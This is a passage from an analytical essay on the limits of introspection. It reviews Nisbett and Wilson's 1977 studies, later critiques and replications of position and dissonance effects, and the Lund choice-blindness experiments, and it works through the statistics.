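| Intelligence | .99 | .94 | .34 to 1.00 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 | −.94 to .79 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 | −.85 to .91 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 | −.86 to .90 |

Observers were as accurate as readers about intelligence, with a correlation of .98, and about as inaccurate on the other judgements. Nisbett and Wilson said the results gave "the strongest possible support" to both predictions, and called accuracy on the last three judgements "literally nil".

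The intervals don't justify that confidence. Each correlation rests on five points, one for each factor, however many women read the file. The usual way to get an interval is to convert the correlation $r$ to a quantity $z$ whose sampling error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{interval} = z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With $n = 5$, the margin of error for $z$ is $1.96/\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.39. For liking, $r = -.31$ gives $z = -0.32$, with an interval from −1.71 to 1.07, or correlations from about −.94 to .79. The result is compatible with readers being either almost perfectly wrong about what influenced their liking or fairly good at identifying it. Agreement between readers and observers is also less certain than it looks. The interval for .77 runs from −.35 to .98, and the one for .84 also includes zero.

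These calculations treat the five factors as a random sample of the things that might influence a judgement. The factors weren't chosen at random, so the intervals are only a rough guide. But Nisbett and Wilson drew a conclusion about influences in general, and anyone who does that has to generalize from those five.

A high correlation over five points can also depend on one of them. Suppose that superb credentials raise ratings of intelligence by 2 points, the spilled coffee raises them by 0.1, the accident lowers them by 0.1, and the other two factors do nothing. Readers report the effect of the credentials correctly but reverse the effects of the coffee and the accident. Their reports still correlate .99 with the real effects, although the correlation over the four smaller factors is −1. Someone could therefore score very well on the intelligence judgement by knowing only that good credentials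 make people seem intelligent.

### What averages leave out

Opposite effects can cancel out in an average, as they might have with the Updike passages. Accurate reports of those effects can cancel out too. If the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like the applicant less, the average effect and the average report could both be zero, even if every reader knew which way it had affected her.

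In 1978 Smith and Miller published a critique that used this weakness. They obtained the data from Nisbett and Bellows and compared each woman's ratings with her own reports. Women who said a factor had raised a rating tended to have given above-average ratings. Smith and Miller called this clear evidence of access to mental processes. MacCoun's master's thesis on the dispute, *In Search of Introspection* (1983), describes the correlations as significant but small.

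They could also arise without any access. A woman who has just rated her liking for the applicant as high knows that she did so. When an experimenter asks about the coffee, she may reason that, since she liked the applicant, the spill can't have put her off and perhaps made the applicant seem human. Her report would then match her rating because she inferred it from the rating. An observer who saw the rating could make the same inference, but the observers in this study didn't see any ratings.

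Smith and Miller complained more generally that the theory was impossible to refute. Nisbett and Wilson could treat a wrong report as evidence that people lack access, and attribute a correct one to a plausible theory that happened to fit. The complaint is fair where they explained after the event why each of their participants' answers had seemed plausible. It has less force against Nisbett and Bellows, who decided beforehand which judgement readers would get right and used observers to measure separately what people find plausible. Their prediction would have failed if the readers had been clearly more accurate than the observers.

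Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people sometimes know more than observers about the causes of their reactions, but attributed this to people's knowledge of private facts about themselves. A man may know, for example, that he has always loathed strangers who slap him on the back. An 18-year-old may say that a loud band made a party better, while a 40-year-old observer would predict that it would make the party worse for himself. Nisbett and Wilson thought such cases were rare, but they never specified how large an advantage over observers would count as evidence against their view.

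Smith and Miller also objected to the word "process", which Nisbett and Wilson had left undefined. Peter White pointed out in 1980 that any process breaks down into smaller ones, so a result at one level is part of the process at another. That year Nisbett and Lee Ross restated the question without the word, asking whether a person knows that a particular response depended on a particular feature of the situation.

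That raised another problem, because each participant in the 1977 studies had seen only one version of the situation. A student who met only the cold Belgian teacher had no warm one to compare him with, and even the experimenters could detect the effect only by comparing groups. Nisbett and Ross replied that ordinary people are in the same position, since "life itself has a between design". Their critics thought it fairer to let people judge many cases with different features, and then ask which features had mattered.

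### Repeated judgements and better-placed observers

In 1980, White asked participants to rate how much they would like each of 32 fictitious people, based on a few pieces of information. One group reported the influence of each piece immediately after every rating, and another group reported it a week later. White calculated accuracy separately for each person. The immediate group was significantly more accurate on three of the traits, and he took this as a sign that they remembered something about the judgements that the others had forgotten. The difference disappeared when he averaged across people, as Nisbett and Bellows had.

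White's result fits the prediction that delay makes reports less accurate. Nisbett and Wilson thought this happens because people forget which causes were present, while White thought they forget the process of judging. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed his data and found no evidence that memory for the process had made reports more accurate.

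Wright and Rip used observers who knew their subjects well. In 1981 they asked 140 high school students and their parents to rank 32 imaginary colleges that differed in five respects. Each person then reported how desirable they had found each feature and estimated the other two family members' answers. People were significantly more accurate about themselves than their relatives were about them, and their reports accounted for 40% more of the variance. This is a harder test than a comparison with strangers, because a mother has years of evidence about her son and had just ranked the same colleges. The son may still have known something about himself that she did not, such as a long-standing wish to leave the state.

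In a 1982 study, Kraut and Lewis warned participants in advance that they would have to report on their judgements. The participants' reports correlated .42 with the actual influence of the factors, which corresponds to about 18% of the variation. Kraut and Lewis then removed whatever could be predicted from the expectations of observers who had not seen the judgements. The correlation fell to .15, or about 2% of the remaining variation, but was still statistically reliable. An outsider could have matched most of the participants' accuracy, but apparently not all of it.

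Studies of mood supported Nisbett and Wilson. Weiss and Brown had women record their mood every day for two months, along with things that might affect it, such as the weather and the day of the week. At the end, the women's opinions of what had mattered differed greatly from the weights in a regression, and observers' opinions were almost identical to the women's. But a regression on diary data can't establish what caused a mood, so it was a doubtful standard for judging the women's causal reports. Wilson, Laser and Stone (1982), in *Judging the Predictors of One's Own Mood*, avoided this problem by asking only what predicted mood, and found a similar result. MacCoun suggested that two months was a long time to remember anything about a passing mood.

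MacCoun designed his own experiment to give introspection a better chance. Students rated 32 fictitious people who differed in sex, intelligence, looks, sociability and politics. He told some students to think aloud, told others to attend carefully to how they used the information, and gave the rest no special instructions. For each student who reported straight afterwards, an observer read the same descriptions and listened to a recording of the student's ratings. Accuracy averaged .35 across all participants. It did not differ reliably between students and observers, between immediate and delayed reports, or between the three sets of instructions. The groups contained 5 to 11 people each, so MacCoun could easily have missed a moderate difference. The task also gave people little chance to do better than a guess. Most students would have expected attractive people to score higher than unattractive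 ones, and they did, by more than a point on a nine-point scale. MacCoun recommended that later researchers choose features with surprising effects.

In 1985 Wilson and Stone reviewed the research comparing people with observers and concluded that people were generally no more accurate about themselves than observers were. In 1987 Gavanski and Hoffman studied a question MacCoun had left open, whether any self-insight comes from paying attention to a judgement or only from noticing how one's ratings vary with the features.

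### What agreement with a stranger proves

These studies all rely on an observer comparison, which tests whether people report the causes of their responses better than outsiders can guess them. Before 1977, psychologists generally counted a correct report as awareness. Nisbett and Wilson argued that a report should count only if it was more accurate than an observer's guess. Otherwise a student who says that good credentials made an applicant seem intelligent would get credit for introspection when she was only repeating common knowledge.

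But when a person and an observer agree, they may have reached the same answer in different ways. If one man bites into a lemon and another only hears about it, both will say it tasted sour. The second man is relying on what he knows about lemons, but that doesn't mean the first man is too. Nisbett and Bellows's correlation of .99 for intelligence can be read the same way, because readers and observers were both right and so would have agreed wherever they got their answers.

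Shared mistakes are harder to explain this way. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers and observers seemed to agree with each other but not with the facts, which suggests that both groups were drawing on the same beliefs. This is the best part of Nisbett and Wilson's case, though it depends on the correlations that are most uncertain when calculated from only five data points.

Another explanation is that both groups gave the answer they thought acceptable. Adair and Spinner argued in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that demand characteristics could account for Nisbett and Wilson's data, and that the similarity between participants and observers was a confounded test. A woman might know that she judged the applicant kinder because the applicant was pretty, but not want to write it down. An observer might be equally reluctant to predict that she would do the same.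 Both would then give the same wrong answer because they were unwilling to report what they believed.

MacCoun suggested instead that observers may introspect too. Someone who hears that an applicant is attractive can imagine meeting her and notice his own reaction. If most people react alike, he can use that reaction to predict theirs. Observers who do this are not relying on general theory alone, so a participant's agreement with them does not show that the participant relied on theory. This explanation works best where both groups are right, because if the observers' imagined reactions really resembled the participants' reactions, they should have led observers to the true effects.

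Being more accurate than observers also doesn't prove that people are introspecting. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that people were more accurate about how they had chosen than observers who had seen all their choices. This rules out inference from those choices alone, but people could still have inferred how they chose from other things they knew about themselves. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, a 2025 paper on training people to introspect, acknowledges that inference is difficult to exclude completely.

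White reviewed the dispute again in 1988 and found it unresolved. Johansson et al. (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, attributed the lack of progress partly to how well Nisbett and Wilson constructed their original article. That article supplied the experiments, a complete theory of where the reports came from, and a method for future studies, and researchers spent the next decade arguing within that framework.

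## Do the 1977 experiments show that introspection fails?

In each of their examples, Nisbett and Wilson claim both that something influenced people and that those people were wrong about its influence. If a pill or an item's position in a row never had the effect the experimenters thought it had, the participants who denied its influence were right. Other researchers have since tried to reproduce several of these effects, with mixed success.

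### Do shoppers favour the right-hand end?

For the stockings, the 1977 paper reported only that shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Wilson and Nisbett published the full figures in 1978, and Nakajima and colleagues quote them. From left to right, the four pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. With 52 shoppers, those percentages must correspond to 6, 9, 16 and 21 choices.

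If position made no difference, each pair should have attracted about 13 shoppers. The standard test squares each difference from 13, adds the squares and divides by 13:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(6-13)^2 + (9-13)^2 + (16-13)^2 + (21-13)^2}{13} = \frac{138}{13} \approx 10.6$$

With four positions, chance alone produces a value this large about once in 70 experiments. That is fairly good evidence of an effect, though a little weaker than it sounds, because Nisbett and Wilson were looking for an effect of smell and might have noticed some other pattern instead. The size of the effect is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54% for the share choosing the right-hand pair.

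Later researchers have found position effects, but not always at the right-hand end. In 1995 Nicholas Christenfeld found that shoppers choosing among identical products in southern California supermarkets preferred the middle, taking 52% of items from the middle row of three and 71% from the middle two rows of four. In a 2005 study, Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues offered passers-by athletic socks and found a preference for the right only when they were under time pressure. In *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* (2006), Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues reported a series of experiments that found this preference in only one spatial arrangement.

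Nakajima and colleagues tried again in Japan. In a university cafeteria, they photographed three adjacent bins of disposable chopsticks at lunchtime and had students estimate from the photos how many pairs remained. On average, diners had taken about 66 pairs from the left bin, 86 from the middle and 129 from the right. One of the researchers then visited three supermarkets and counted the gaps in rows of identical products, as Christenfeld had done. Where a product filled four rows, shoppers had taken 127, 143, 165 and 181 items from the rows, going from left to right. The researchers could not explain why shoppers in Japan favoured the right and shoppers in California the middle, but they suspected that hurry and right-handedness played a part.

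Position can clearly affect what people take, but the 1977 result doesn't reliably predict which end of a shelf they will favor. The Japanese studies also tested only the effect of position, and the researchers didn't ask diners why they had reached for the right-hand bin.

Nisbett and Wilson thought position was too odd a reason for people to think of. Yet Kuehberger and colleagues found that people could correctly predict the position bias when they had enough help imagining the situation. People may therefore be able to recognize the influence of position but rarely consider it.

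### Pills and essays

Two later studies failed to reproduce the result of Storms and Nisbett's insomnia experiment. Kellogg and Baron found the opposite in 1975. Insomniacs who expected the pill to arouse them took longer to fall asleep, as they would with an ordinary placebo effect. Bootzin, Herman and Nicassio also failed to reproduce the original finding in 1976. The difference that Storms and Nisbett saw between their groups may have been due to chance. In that case, a man who said he had slept better because his exam went well could have been right, and Nisbett and Wilson had no grounds for preferring their explanation to his.

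Research on cognitive dissonance is a larger part of their case. In one standard method, called induced compliance, researchers have people write essays against their own opinion, as Bem and McConnell did. The theory predicts that people who feel they freely chose to write will change their opinion more.

In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) defend the largest test of this prediction so far. They and others ran it in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants, and based it on a 1983 study by Croyle and Cooper that had only ten people in each condition. People who felt free to refuse to write the essay did not change their opinion significantly more than people who felt less free. But both groups ended up less opposed to the position they had defended than people who wrote a neutral essay.

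Critics replied that the experiment had not taken away enough freedom. Participants meant to feel they had little choice rated their freedom at the middle of the scale, so they too may have felt responsible for what they wrote. Sleegers and colleagues answered that nine earlier studies had recorded even higher ratings in that condition, and researchers had still interpreted the results as support for the theory. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that essay writers who felt freer had changed their opinions more. Sleegers and colleagues pointed out that people with strong opinions may both resist changing them and feel less free when writing against them, which would produce the same correlation.

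They accepted that the setting may have changed since the 1980s, because consent forms now emphasize that taking part is voluntary. They also did not claim to have refuted dissonance theory, since they had tested only one way of producing dissonance. Still, most of the earlier experiments they list averaged fewer than 25 people per condition, so the older evidence is too weak to outweigh their result.

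A participant who said that his freedom to refuse had nothing to do with his change of opinion may therefore have been right. Bem and McConnell's finding about memory is more secure, although they had only 48 participants. It requires only that the essay writers' opinions shifted without the writers noticing, whether or not free choice caused the shift. The 39 laboratories confirmed that writing against one's opinion can change it, but this result doesn't show how well people remember their earlier opinion.

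Other errors do not depend on the disputed effects. Shoppers who called their stockings the sheerest were mistaken even if the position effect was due to chance, because all the pairs were identical. Goethals and Reckman could check the students' memories against their original answers about busing.

When people reported an influence that the experimenters could not detect, a better experiment could prove them right. For example, if a larger study found that the description of the messy crib does make Updike's scene more powerful, the 86% of readers who said so would have been correct.

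### How many shoppers did position move?

Virtually all the shoppers in the stockings study denied that position had affected their choice. Even if the position effect was real, the figures don't show that virtually all of them were wrong.

Without a position effect, each pair would have attracted 25% of the choices. The two pairs on the right attracted 31% and 40%, so their combined excess was

$$(31 - 25) + (40 - 25) = 21$$

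percentage points. Position could have produced this result by changing the choices of 21% of the shoppers, or 11 of the 52. The other 41 might have picked the same pair wherever it lay. If they said that position had made no difference to their choice, they were right, although they were still wrong if they said that their pair was better made.

The same calculation for the Japanese field studies gives even smaller figures.

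| Setting | Shares from left to right | Smallest share that position must have moved |
|---|---|---|
| Stockings | 12, 17, 31, 40% | 21% |
| Cafeteria chopsticks | 24, 31, 46% | 13% |
| Supermarket products in four rows | 21, 23, 27, 29% | 6% |
| Supermarket products in three rows | 30, 34, 36% | 3% |
| Supermarket products in two rows | 46, 54% | 4% |

These are minimum figures. If position drew some people to the right and others to the left, the two effects would partly cancel, and the totals wouldn't show how many people it had affected. The minimum of 21% also depends on assuming that position affected only shoppers who would otherwise have chosen a pair on the left. If instead some shoppers ignored position and their choices were spread evenly, there were at most about 24 of them, because only 6 people chose the leftmost pair. The remaining 28 or so would have been responding to position,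 though some of them would have picked the same pair anyway.

So the study shows that some denials were probably false, but not how many or whose. A large effect is better evidence of widespread error. A reader made a similar objection to the shock experiment in a comment on *The limits of introspection*, a post by the blogger Yvain about the 1977 paper. Only 3 of the 12 people who took the pill said they had attributed their symptoms to it. The reader suggested that perhaps those three were the only people the pill had affected, and that everyone had introspected correctly.

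The group as a whole took four times as much current as the comparison group. If nine of the twelve took only as much as the comparison group, the other three must have averaged

$$\frac{12 \times 4 - 9 \times 1}{3} = 13$$

times as much. This is hard to believe. If the pill really had the effect that Nisbett and Schachter reported, it probably affected some of the people who said it hadn't. With the stockings, no such extreme assumption is necessary to defend most of the shoppers.

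### Why the last pair might win

Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), defend even the shoppers whom position did influence, reviving an argument that Smith and Miller made in 1978. Wilson and Nisbett had confirmed that people looked along the row from left to right. If a shopper compares each pair with the one before and switches whenever the new one is no worse, she ends up with the last pair, because the stockings are identical. She has judged by quality throughout, and position mattered only because it determined the order in which she looked.

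If every shopper had followed this rule perfectly, all 52 would have chosen the right-hand pair, but only 21 did. A looser version fits better. Suppose that the shopper keeps a current favourite, compares it with each new pair in turn, and, finding nothing to separate them, is equally likely to keep the old one or switch. The leftmost pair then has to survive three comparisons, while the rightmost has to win only one:

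$$\tfrac{1}{8},\quad \tfrac{1}{8},\quad \tfrac{1}{4},\quad \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For 52 shoppers, this predicts 6.5, 6.5, 13 and 26 choices; the actual numbers were 6, 9, 16 and 21. Chance would produce differences at least this large nearly half the time. The shoppers could therefore have chosen more often from the right-hand end without liking that position or preferring newer things to older ones. The explanation assumes that they judged the pairs afresh at each comparison. If they had formed one lasting impression of each pair and then picked the best, the order would have made no difference.

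Newell and Shanks conclude that such a shopper is right to say that she chose based on quality and that position did not influence her. They compare her with someone who views apartments on four successive days and takes the one she saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

They distinguish between proximal causes, which act when a person decides, and distal causes, which act earlier. A diner may order spinach because she believes it is healthy, and believe this because her mother told her so in childhood. Even if she has forgotten her mother's advice, she can still correctly say that she ordered spinach because she believes it is healthy. On this view, the position of the stockings is at best a distal cause.

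Philosophers make a related distinction between the reason a person acts for and the causes of her action. Her reason is what she saw as counting in favour of the choice. The causes include anything that made a difference, whether or not she considered it. "They seemed sheerer" can be the shopper's genuine reason for choosing a pair of stockings even if their position in the row made them seem so.

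But this does not make her denial true. In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, a reply to their critics, Shanks and Newell say that a reported thought caused an action if the action would not have happened without the thought. By the same standard, position caused some of the choices, because some shoppers would have taken a different pair if the interviewer had arranged the same four pairs in a different order. Any of those shoppers who said that position had not affected her was wrong, even if she was sincerely judging quality.

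The apartment example avoids this difficulty because the weekday itself has no effect on the choice. If the woman had seen the same apartments in the same order from Tuesday to Friday, she would presumably have chosen the same one. But seeing the apartment last may have influenced her, and she may not know that either. Newell and Shanks have a better objection to the interviewer's question. Nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared each pair with the one before, and they might well have said yes.

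### Three shoppers who give the same answer

In *Stranger than Fiction* (2017), the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti imagines three people in the stockings study who all choose the right-hand pair and say they did so because it was the most brightly coloured.

Sylvia really believed her pair was the brightest, and she chose it for that reason. Position may have made the stockings stand out, and she may have experienced this as brightness, where someone else would have experienced it as softness. Her explanation of the choice is therefore correct, even though the pair was not the brightest.

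Roberto chose his pair because of its position and had no view about its colour until the interviewer questioned him. He then came up with a plausible explanation and believed it. Nisbett and Wilson thought their participants confabulated in this way.

Swati also chose because of position, but she took the interviewer's "why" as a request to justify her choice. She looked for something that would make a pair of stockings worth choosing and mentioned brightness. Her justification is bad, since all the pairs were equally bright, but she has not misreported the cause of her choice because she was not trying to report it.

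The survey made Swati's interpretation natural. The interviewer had asked which article was the best quality, and someone who then hears "why?" may think they're being asked what makes it the best. But this explains only the first answers. The interviewer then asked directly about position, and it's harder to hear that question as a request for a justification.

Bortolotti thinks that some participants may have been like Sylvia or Swati, but she assumes, as Nisbett and Wilson did, that Roberto is typical. The 1977 results can't show whether he is, because all three shoppers would have said the same thing. An experimenter might distinguish Sylvia from Roberto by asking people to rate each pair as they came to it. Sylvia would rate the last pair as brighter before she chose it. But rating the pairs might change how people chose, and a shopper might notice that she had given every pair the same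 number.

Bortolotti also points out that Sylvia knows less than she seems to. She knows that she chose the stockings because they looked brightest, but not that a different pair might have looked brightest if the row had been in another order. For predicting whether she would buy the stockings again, being unaware of the source of her belief matters nearly as much as being unaware of the source of her choice, because nothing in her explanation suggests that she might prefer a different pair tomorrow.

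### What would count as a fair test?

Newell and Shanks propose four criteria for measuring people's awareness properly. The measure should be reliable, meaning that the answers don't depend on things that don't affect the behaviour, such as a wish to look sensible. It should be relevant, asking only about information that matters to the behaviour. It should be immediate, so that people have no time to forget. And it should be sensitive, giving people the best conditions for recalling what they know, for instance by showing them again what they saw when they chose.

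The stockings study does well on immediacy, because the interviewer asked for an explanation as soon as the shopper announced her choice. It does less well on reliability, because embarrassment may have kept some shoppers from admitting that position had affected them. Newell and Shanks mainly criticize its relevance, because they think the interviewer should have asked about the comparisons rather than about position.

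The experiment with the warm and cold teacher is less vulnerable to this last criticism, because the students did not have to recall a remote event. They had just rated how much they liked the teacher, and that liking was presumably still in their minds when they judged his appearance. It could still have been influencing them when the experimenters asked whether it had affected those judgements, but most students said that it had not.

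Several commentaries published with Newell and Shanks's paper rejected its treatment of causes. Ingram and Prochownik (2014), in *Restrictive and dynamic conceptions of the unconscious*, called the distinction between distal and proximal causes a weak point that did not explain away unconscious influences. Shanks and Newell answered that forgetting where a belief came from is quite different from being influenced unconsciously. They argued that once the mother's advice has produced a belief that the diner can report, the advice is irrelevant to understanding her decision.

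That is a sensible way to decide whether the diner ordered unconsciously. It helps less in deciding whether she knows why she likes spinach, which was closer to Nisbett and Wilson's concern. She could be conscious of her decision and still unable to say what led to it.

Sher and Winkielman (2014) accepted that much of the evidence for unconscious influence depends on how well experiments measure what people can report. But they thought Newell and Shanks had understated the evidence and ignored reasons to expect that people can do things they cannot report on. Other commentators argued that decisions should be assumed to be unconscious unless someone can prove otherwise. Shanks and Newell put the burden of proof on those who claim that decisions are unconscious. When an experiment fits both views, as the stockings study does, the initial assumption can determine the conclusion.

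Ogilvie and Carruthers gave the most telling reply. They argued that people may describe a decision accurately without having been conscious of that knowledge when they decided, and without the knowledge having influenced them. Shanks and Newell conceded that many tests measure knowledge a person may have constructed afterwards, and that even when the test comes right after the decision, it is hard to establish that the knowledge played a part in it.

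This concession weakens their own defence of the shoppers. The defence works only if, before choosing, the shopper thought the last pair was at least as good as the others. The interviewer recorded only that she said so afterwards, and Roberto would have said the same.

### Looking for a reason that isn't there

In *Degraded conditions*, a commentary on Newell and Shanks, the philosopher Louise Antony (2014) objects to drawing conclusions about ordinary choices from the stockings study. Shoppers had no good reason to prefer one pair to another, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. Antony calls the set-up a virtual invitation to confabulate. Introspection might be highly reliable when people have reasons for what they do, and they might guess only when they look for a reason and can't find one. She compares judging introspection by such cases to testing colour vision in the dark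 and concluding that people are terrible at seeing colours.

She admits that a fairer experiment would be hard to design, because the experimenter would need to know for certain what a person's real reason was. It is much easier to set up an experiment in which the person has to be wrong, but that doesn't make it a good guide to normal conditions.

Her argument shows that we can infer very little about the error rate among people choosing a house from the error rate among people choosing between identical stockings. It is less successful as a complete defence of introspection. People in a dark room can tell that it is dark, and they don't confidently name the colours around them. But the shoppers didn't say that they had looked for a reason and found none. They gave answers about the stockings with no apparent sense that anything was missing, so they could not have used their confidence to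 tell whether conditions were good or bad.

Antony also counts a decision as degraded if it is hard and the reasons do not clearly favour one option, or if emotions play a part in it. Many of the choices people have to explain are like this. Bortolotti gives the example of a company director who says she hired Tim over Arya because he was more confident and had more experience, when the two were equally impressive on both counts. The director had plenty of real information about the candidates, but none of it favoured either one. Antony's defence is weakest for close decisions like this, which are the ones people are most likely to be asked to explain.

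Her objection also does not apply equally to all of the 1977 studies. The students who watched the Belgian teacher had a real face and accent to judge, and could have had good reasons for finding them attractive or irritating. Many still did not notice that his manner had influenced these judgments, or thought instead that the judgments had influenced how much they liked him.

*Telling Just What We Know*, a December 2025 article in the journal *Philosophy*, makes the more basic objection that sceptics are confused about introspection in two ways. First, they expect it to reveal the psychological causes of a decision process, when its proper object is the process itself. Second, they treat answers that people reach by reasoning or retrospection as if they came from introspection. On this view, a shopper who looks back on her choice and works out what must have led to it may be wrong, but her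 mistake is not a failure of introspection.

This fits the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which limits introspection to one's own mental states and processes. The order of items in a row is not a mental state, so nobody could detect its influence by introspection, just as nobody could learn that way that cheap wine caused a headache. At most, the shopper could have observed her own comparing and preferring as it happened, and the interviewer did not ask about that.

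The argument also supports Nisbett and Wilson, though, because they held that people who report such causes are not introspecting at all. That is what we should expect if introspection cannot detect causes. In that case, the stockings study would not be evidence about whether introspection is reliable, but it would still be a reason for caution about asking people why they chose something.

Carruthers uses confabulation to support his view that people interpret even their own beliefs and desires. He argues that people who confabulate have no sense that they are interpreting themselves, so people may be doing it all the time. Good and bad explanations feel the same to the person giving them, which is a problem for anyone who trusts introspection because it feels direct. But it doesn't follow that all self-knowledge has the same source. Bortolotti objects that people who confabulate usually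 do know what they chose and what they like. Roberto is wrong about why he picked the right-hand stockings, but nothing in the experiment suggests that he is wrong about preferring them.

Wilson has continued to defend the central idea, but in a form that leaves more room for accurate answers. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) describe someone who likes a Monet painting and tries to say why. They write that people often find this difficult, and that the reasons that come to mind are those that are easy to remember and sound plausible, "even if they are not completely accurate". In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson had described their participants as virtually never accurate. The milder claim could be true even if most of the shoppers were right that position hadn't changed their choice, and Sylvia knew exactly why she made hers. It is also easier to defend now that some of the original effects are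 in doubt.

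## Do people notice when they are handed a choice they did not make?

In the stocking study, any one shopper might have been right about her reasons, because nobody knew what had made her choose. To prove that a particular person has given a false reason, an experimenter needs a choice that the stated reason could not have caused. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden produced such choices with a card trick.

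### The card trick

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) had an experimenter hold up two photographs of women's faces and ask which was more attractive. He had hidden a copy of each photograph behind the other. When the participant pointed to a face, he laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table, and she picked it up and explained her choice. Usually it was the face she had chosen. But in three of the 15 pairs, he used his sleeve to cover the photograph she had pointed to and slid over the hidden one, so she was holding the face she had turned down.

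Suppose a man chooses a blonde woman's face, is shown a dark-haired woman's face as his choice, and says he chose her for her dark hair. That can't have been his reason, because the woman he chose was blonde. Some participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had not chosen. Such an answer shows that an individual is mistaken, without comparing groups or assuming anything about position effects. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" when someone fails to report that the option presented as their choice is not the one they chose.

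Many answers were less clear, since a remark about a nice nose could fit either face. A few participants described the face they had chosen, praising a smile when the woman on the card they were handed looked solemn. They must have remembered something about their original choice even though they accepted the wrong card.

The researchers tested 120 people. They gave some two seconds to look at each pair of faces, others five seconds, and the rest as long as they liked. The faces in each pair were either fairly similar or clearly different. After the researchers excluded two people who had seen how the trick worked, 354 swaps remained. Participants immediately reported 46 of them, or 13%. Unlimited time helped, but even people who had unlimited time and saw dissimilar faces immediately reported no more than 27% of the swaps. Across all the groups, similarity made no difference.

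Someone might notice a swap and say nothing, so the experimenters interviewed everyone afterwards. They asked what people thought of the experiment, then whether anything had seemed odd, and eventually told them about the trick. Anyone who then claimed to have noticed it looked through the pictures and picked out the suspicious ones, and the researchers credited correct picks even if the person also made wrong ones. In total, participants detected at most 26% of the swaps. Before revealing the trick, the interviewers had described it as a hypothetical experiment, and 84% of the people who had noticed nothing said they would have noticed the swaps.

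### Do made-up reasons sound different?

People explained choices they had never made with as much emotion, detail and confidence as they explained their real ones, according to raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap.

In 2006, Johansson et al. looked much harder for a difference between people's explanations of real choices and their explanations of swapped ones. They repeated the experiment with 80 people, who caught 27.5% of the swaps. For about half of the explanations, the experimenter nodded and asked prompting questions to keep the person talking for up to a minute. The experiment produced 228 usable explanations of real choices and 163 of undetected swaps. The researchers counted hedges such as "perhaps", pauses, laughter, nouns and adjectives, and tried several markers that other psychologists had used to detect lies.

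The researchers found two differences, both only in the longer explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words when people explained real choices and 7.8% when they explained swapped ones, and positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. Neither difference appeared in the explanations from 2005. The researchers list 53 comparisons between real and swapped choices, so two or three should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Using similar word counts, they found more than 20 differences between men and women, so their methods could detect some differences.

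Similar wording is weak evidence that people also make up their reasons for real choices, a radical interpretation the Lund researchers had already raised in 2005. People were saying what was attractive about the photograph they were holding, whether or not they had chosen it, so a true reason and an invented one could easily come out in the same words. About half of what they said also wasn't strictly about the choice.

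### Jam, morals and votes

*The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024), a doctoral thesis from the Lund group, counts at least 60 studies that have found choice blindness. Researchers have since also swapped people's ratings of AI answers. In a study of jam and tea reported in *Choice Blindness* (2006), an earlier Lund dissertation, people tasted or smelled two varieties, chose one, and were then secretly given the other to sample. They detected no more than a third of the swaps. Swaps can be much easier to notice when the goods are familiar. When Somerville and McGowan let children choose between brands of chocolate they knew, the children caught about 85% of the swaps.

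The Lund group then turned to opinions. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg secretly reversed some of people's answers to a survey on moral questions, and in 2013 they and others reported doing the same with answers about political issues before a Swedish election. In both studies, people defended the opposite of positions they had just taken. In the political study, some also changed how they intended to vote.

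Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tested whether people in Argentina would notice changes to their political answers just before the 2015 presidential run-off. Trained magicians stopped 56 people in Buenos Aires, had them mark how far they agreed with 12 statements, and switched the questionnaire for one with some answers reversed. The magicians asked participants to justify 131 of the reversed answers, and participants objected to 53 of them (40%). Those who objected assumed they had made a mistake when filling in the form, and nobody suspected a trick. Nobody changed their vote, even after the magicians added up the altered answers and told participants that they sided with the other candidate.

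The researchers then ran the survey online, and 3,106 people finished it. For most of them, the program reversed two of the four answers it showed back to them. Participants said how confident they were in each answer and whether they would change it if they could. They kept 55% of the 4,848 reversed answers. They also changed about 7% of the unaltered answers, so some of the changes to reversed answers were probably second thoughts rather than signs that people had noticed the reversal.

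Strong opinions were much harder to reverse than weak ones. When people had barely agreed or disagreed with a statement, they corrected only about a quarter of the reversals. The program also made reversals easier to accept by moving every reversed answer to a mild position just past the midpoint, so someone who had strongly supported a policy was shown as only mildly opposing it.

Even people who corrected nothing seemed to register the reversals. Of the 816 who let both stand, 60% were less confident in both reversed answers than in either of the genuine ones. If the reversals had made no difference, only one in six should have been. People tend to feel less sure of mild answers, which could explain part of this. But average confidence was still lower for reversed answers than for equally mild genuine ones, at 74 against 80 on a 100-point scale.

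### Does a swap change what people want?

If people accept a swapped face as their choice, they may come to prefer it. Vogel and his colleagues tested this online by showing 200 people the same pairs of faces a second time. After missing a swap, people were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected.

One weakness of this comparison is that people miss more swaps when they had little preference to begin with, and they would be most likely to switch on those pairs anyway. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare all the swapped pairs, including the ones people caught, with all the unswapped pairs. The Argentine survey did compare whole groups, although it measured voting intentions rather than opinions on the statements. Of the people whose answers the program had reversed, 5% changed their voting intention, against 3.9% of a control group, a difference well within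 chance.

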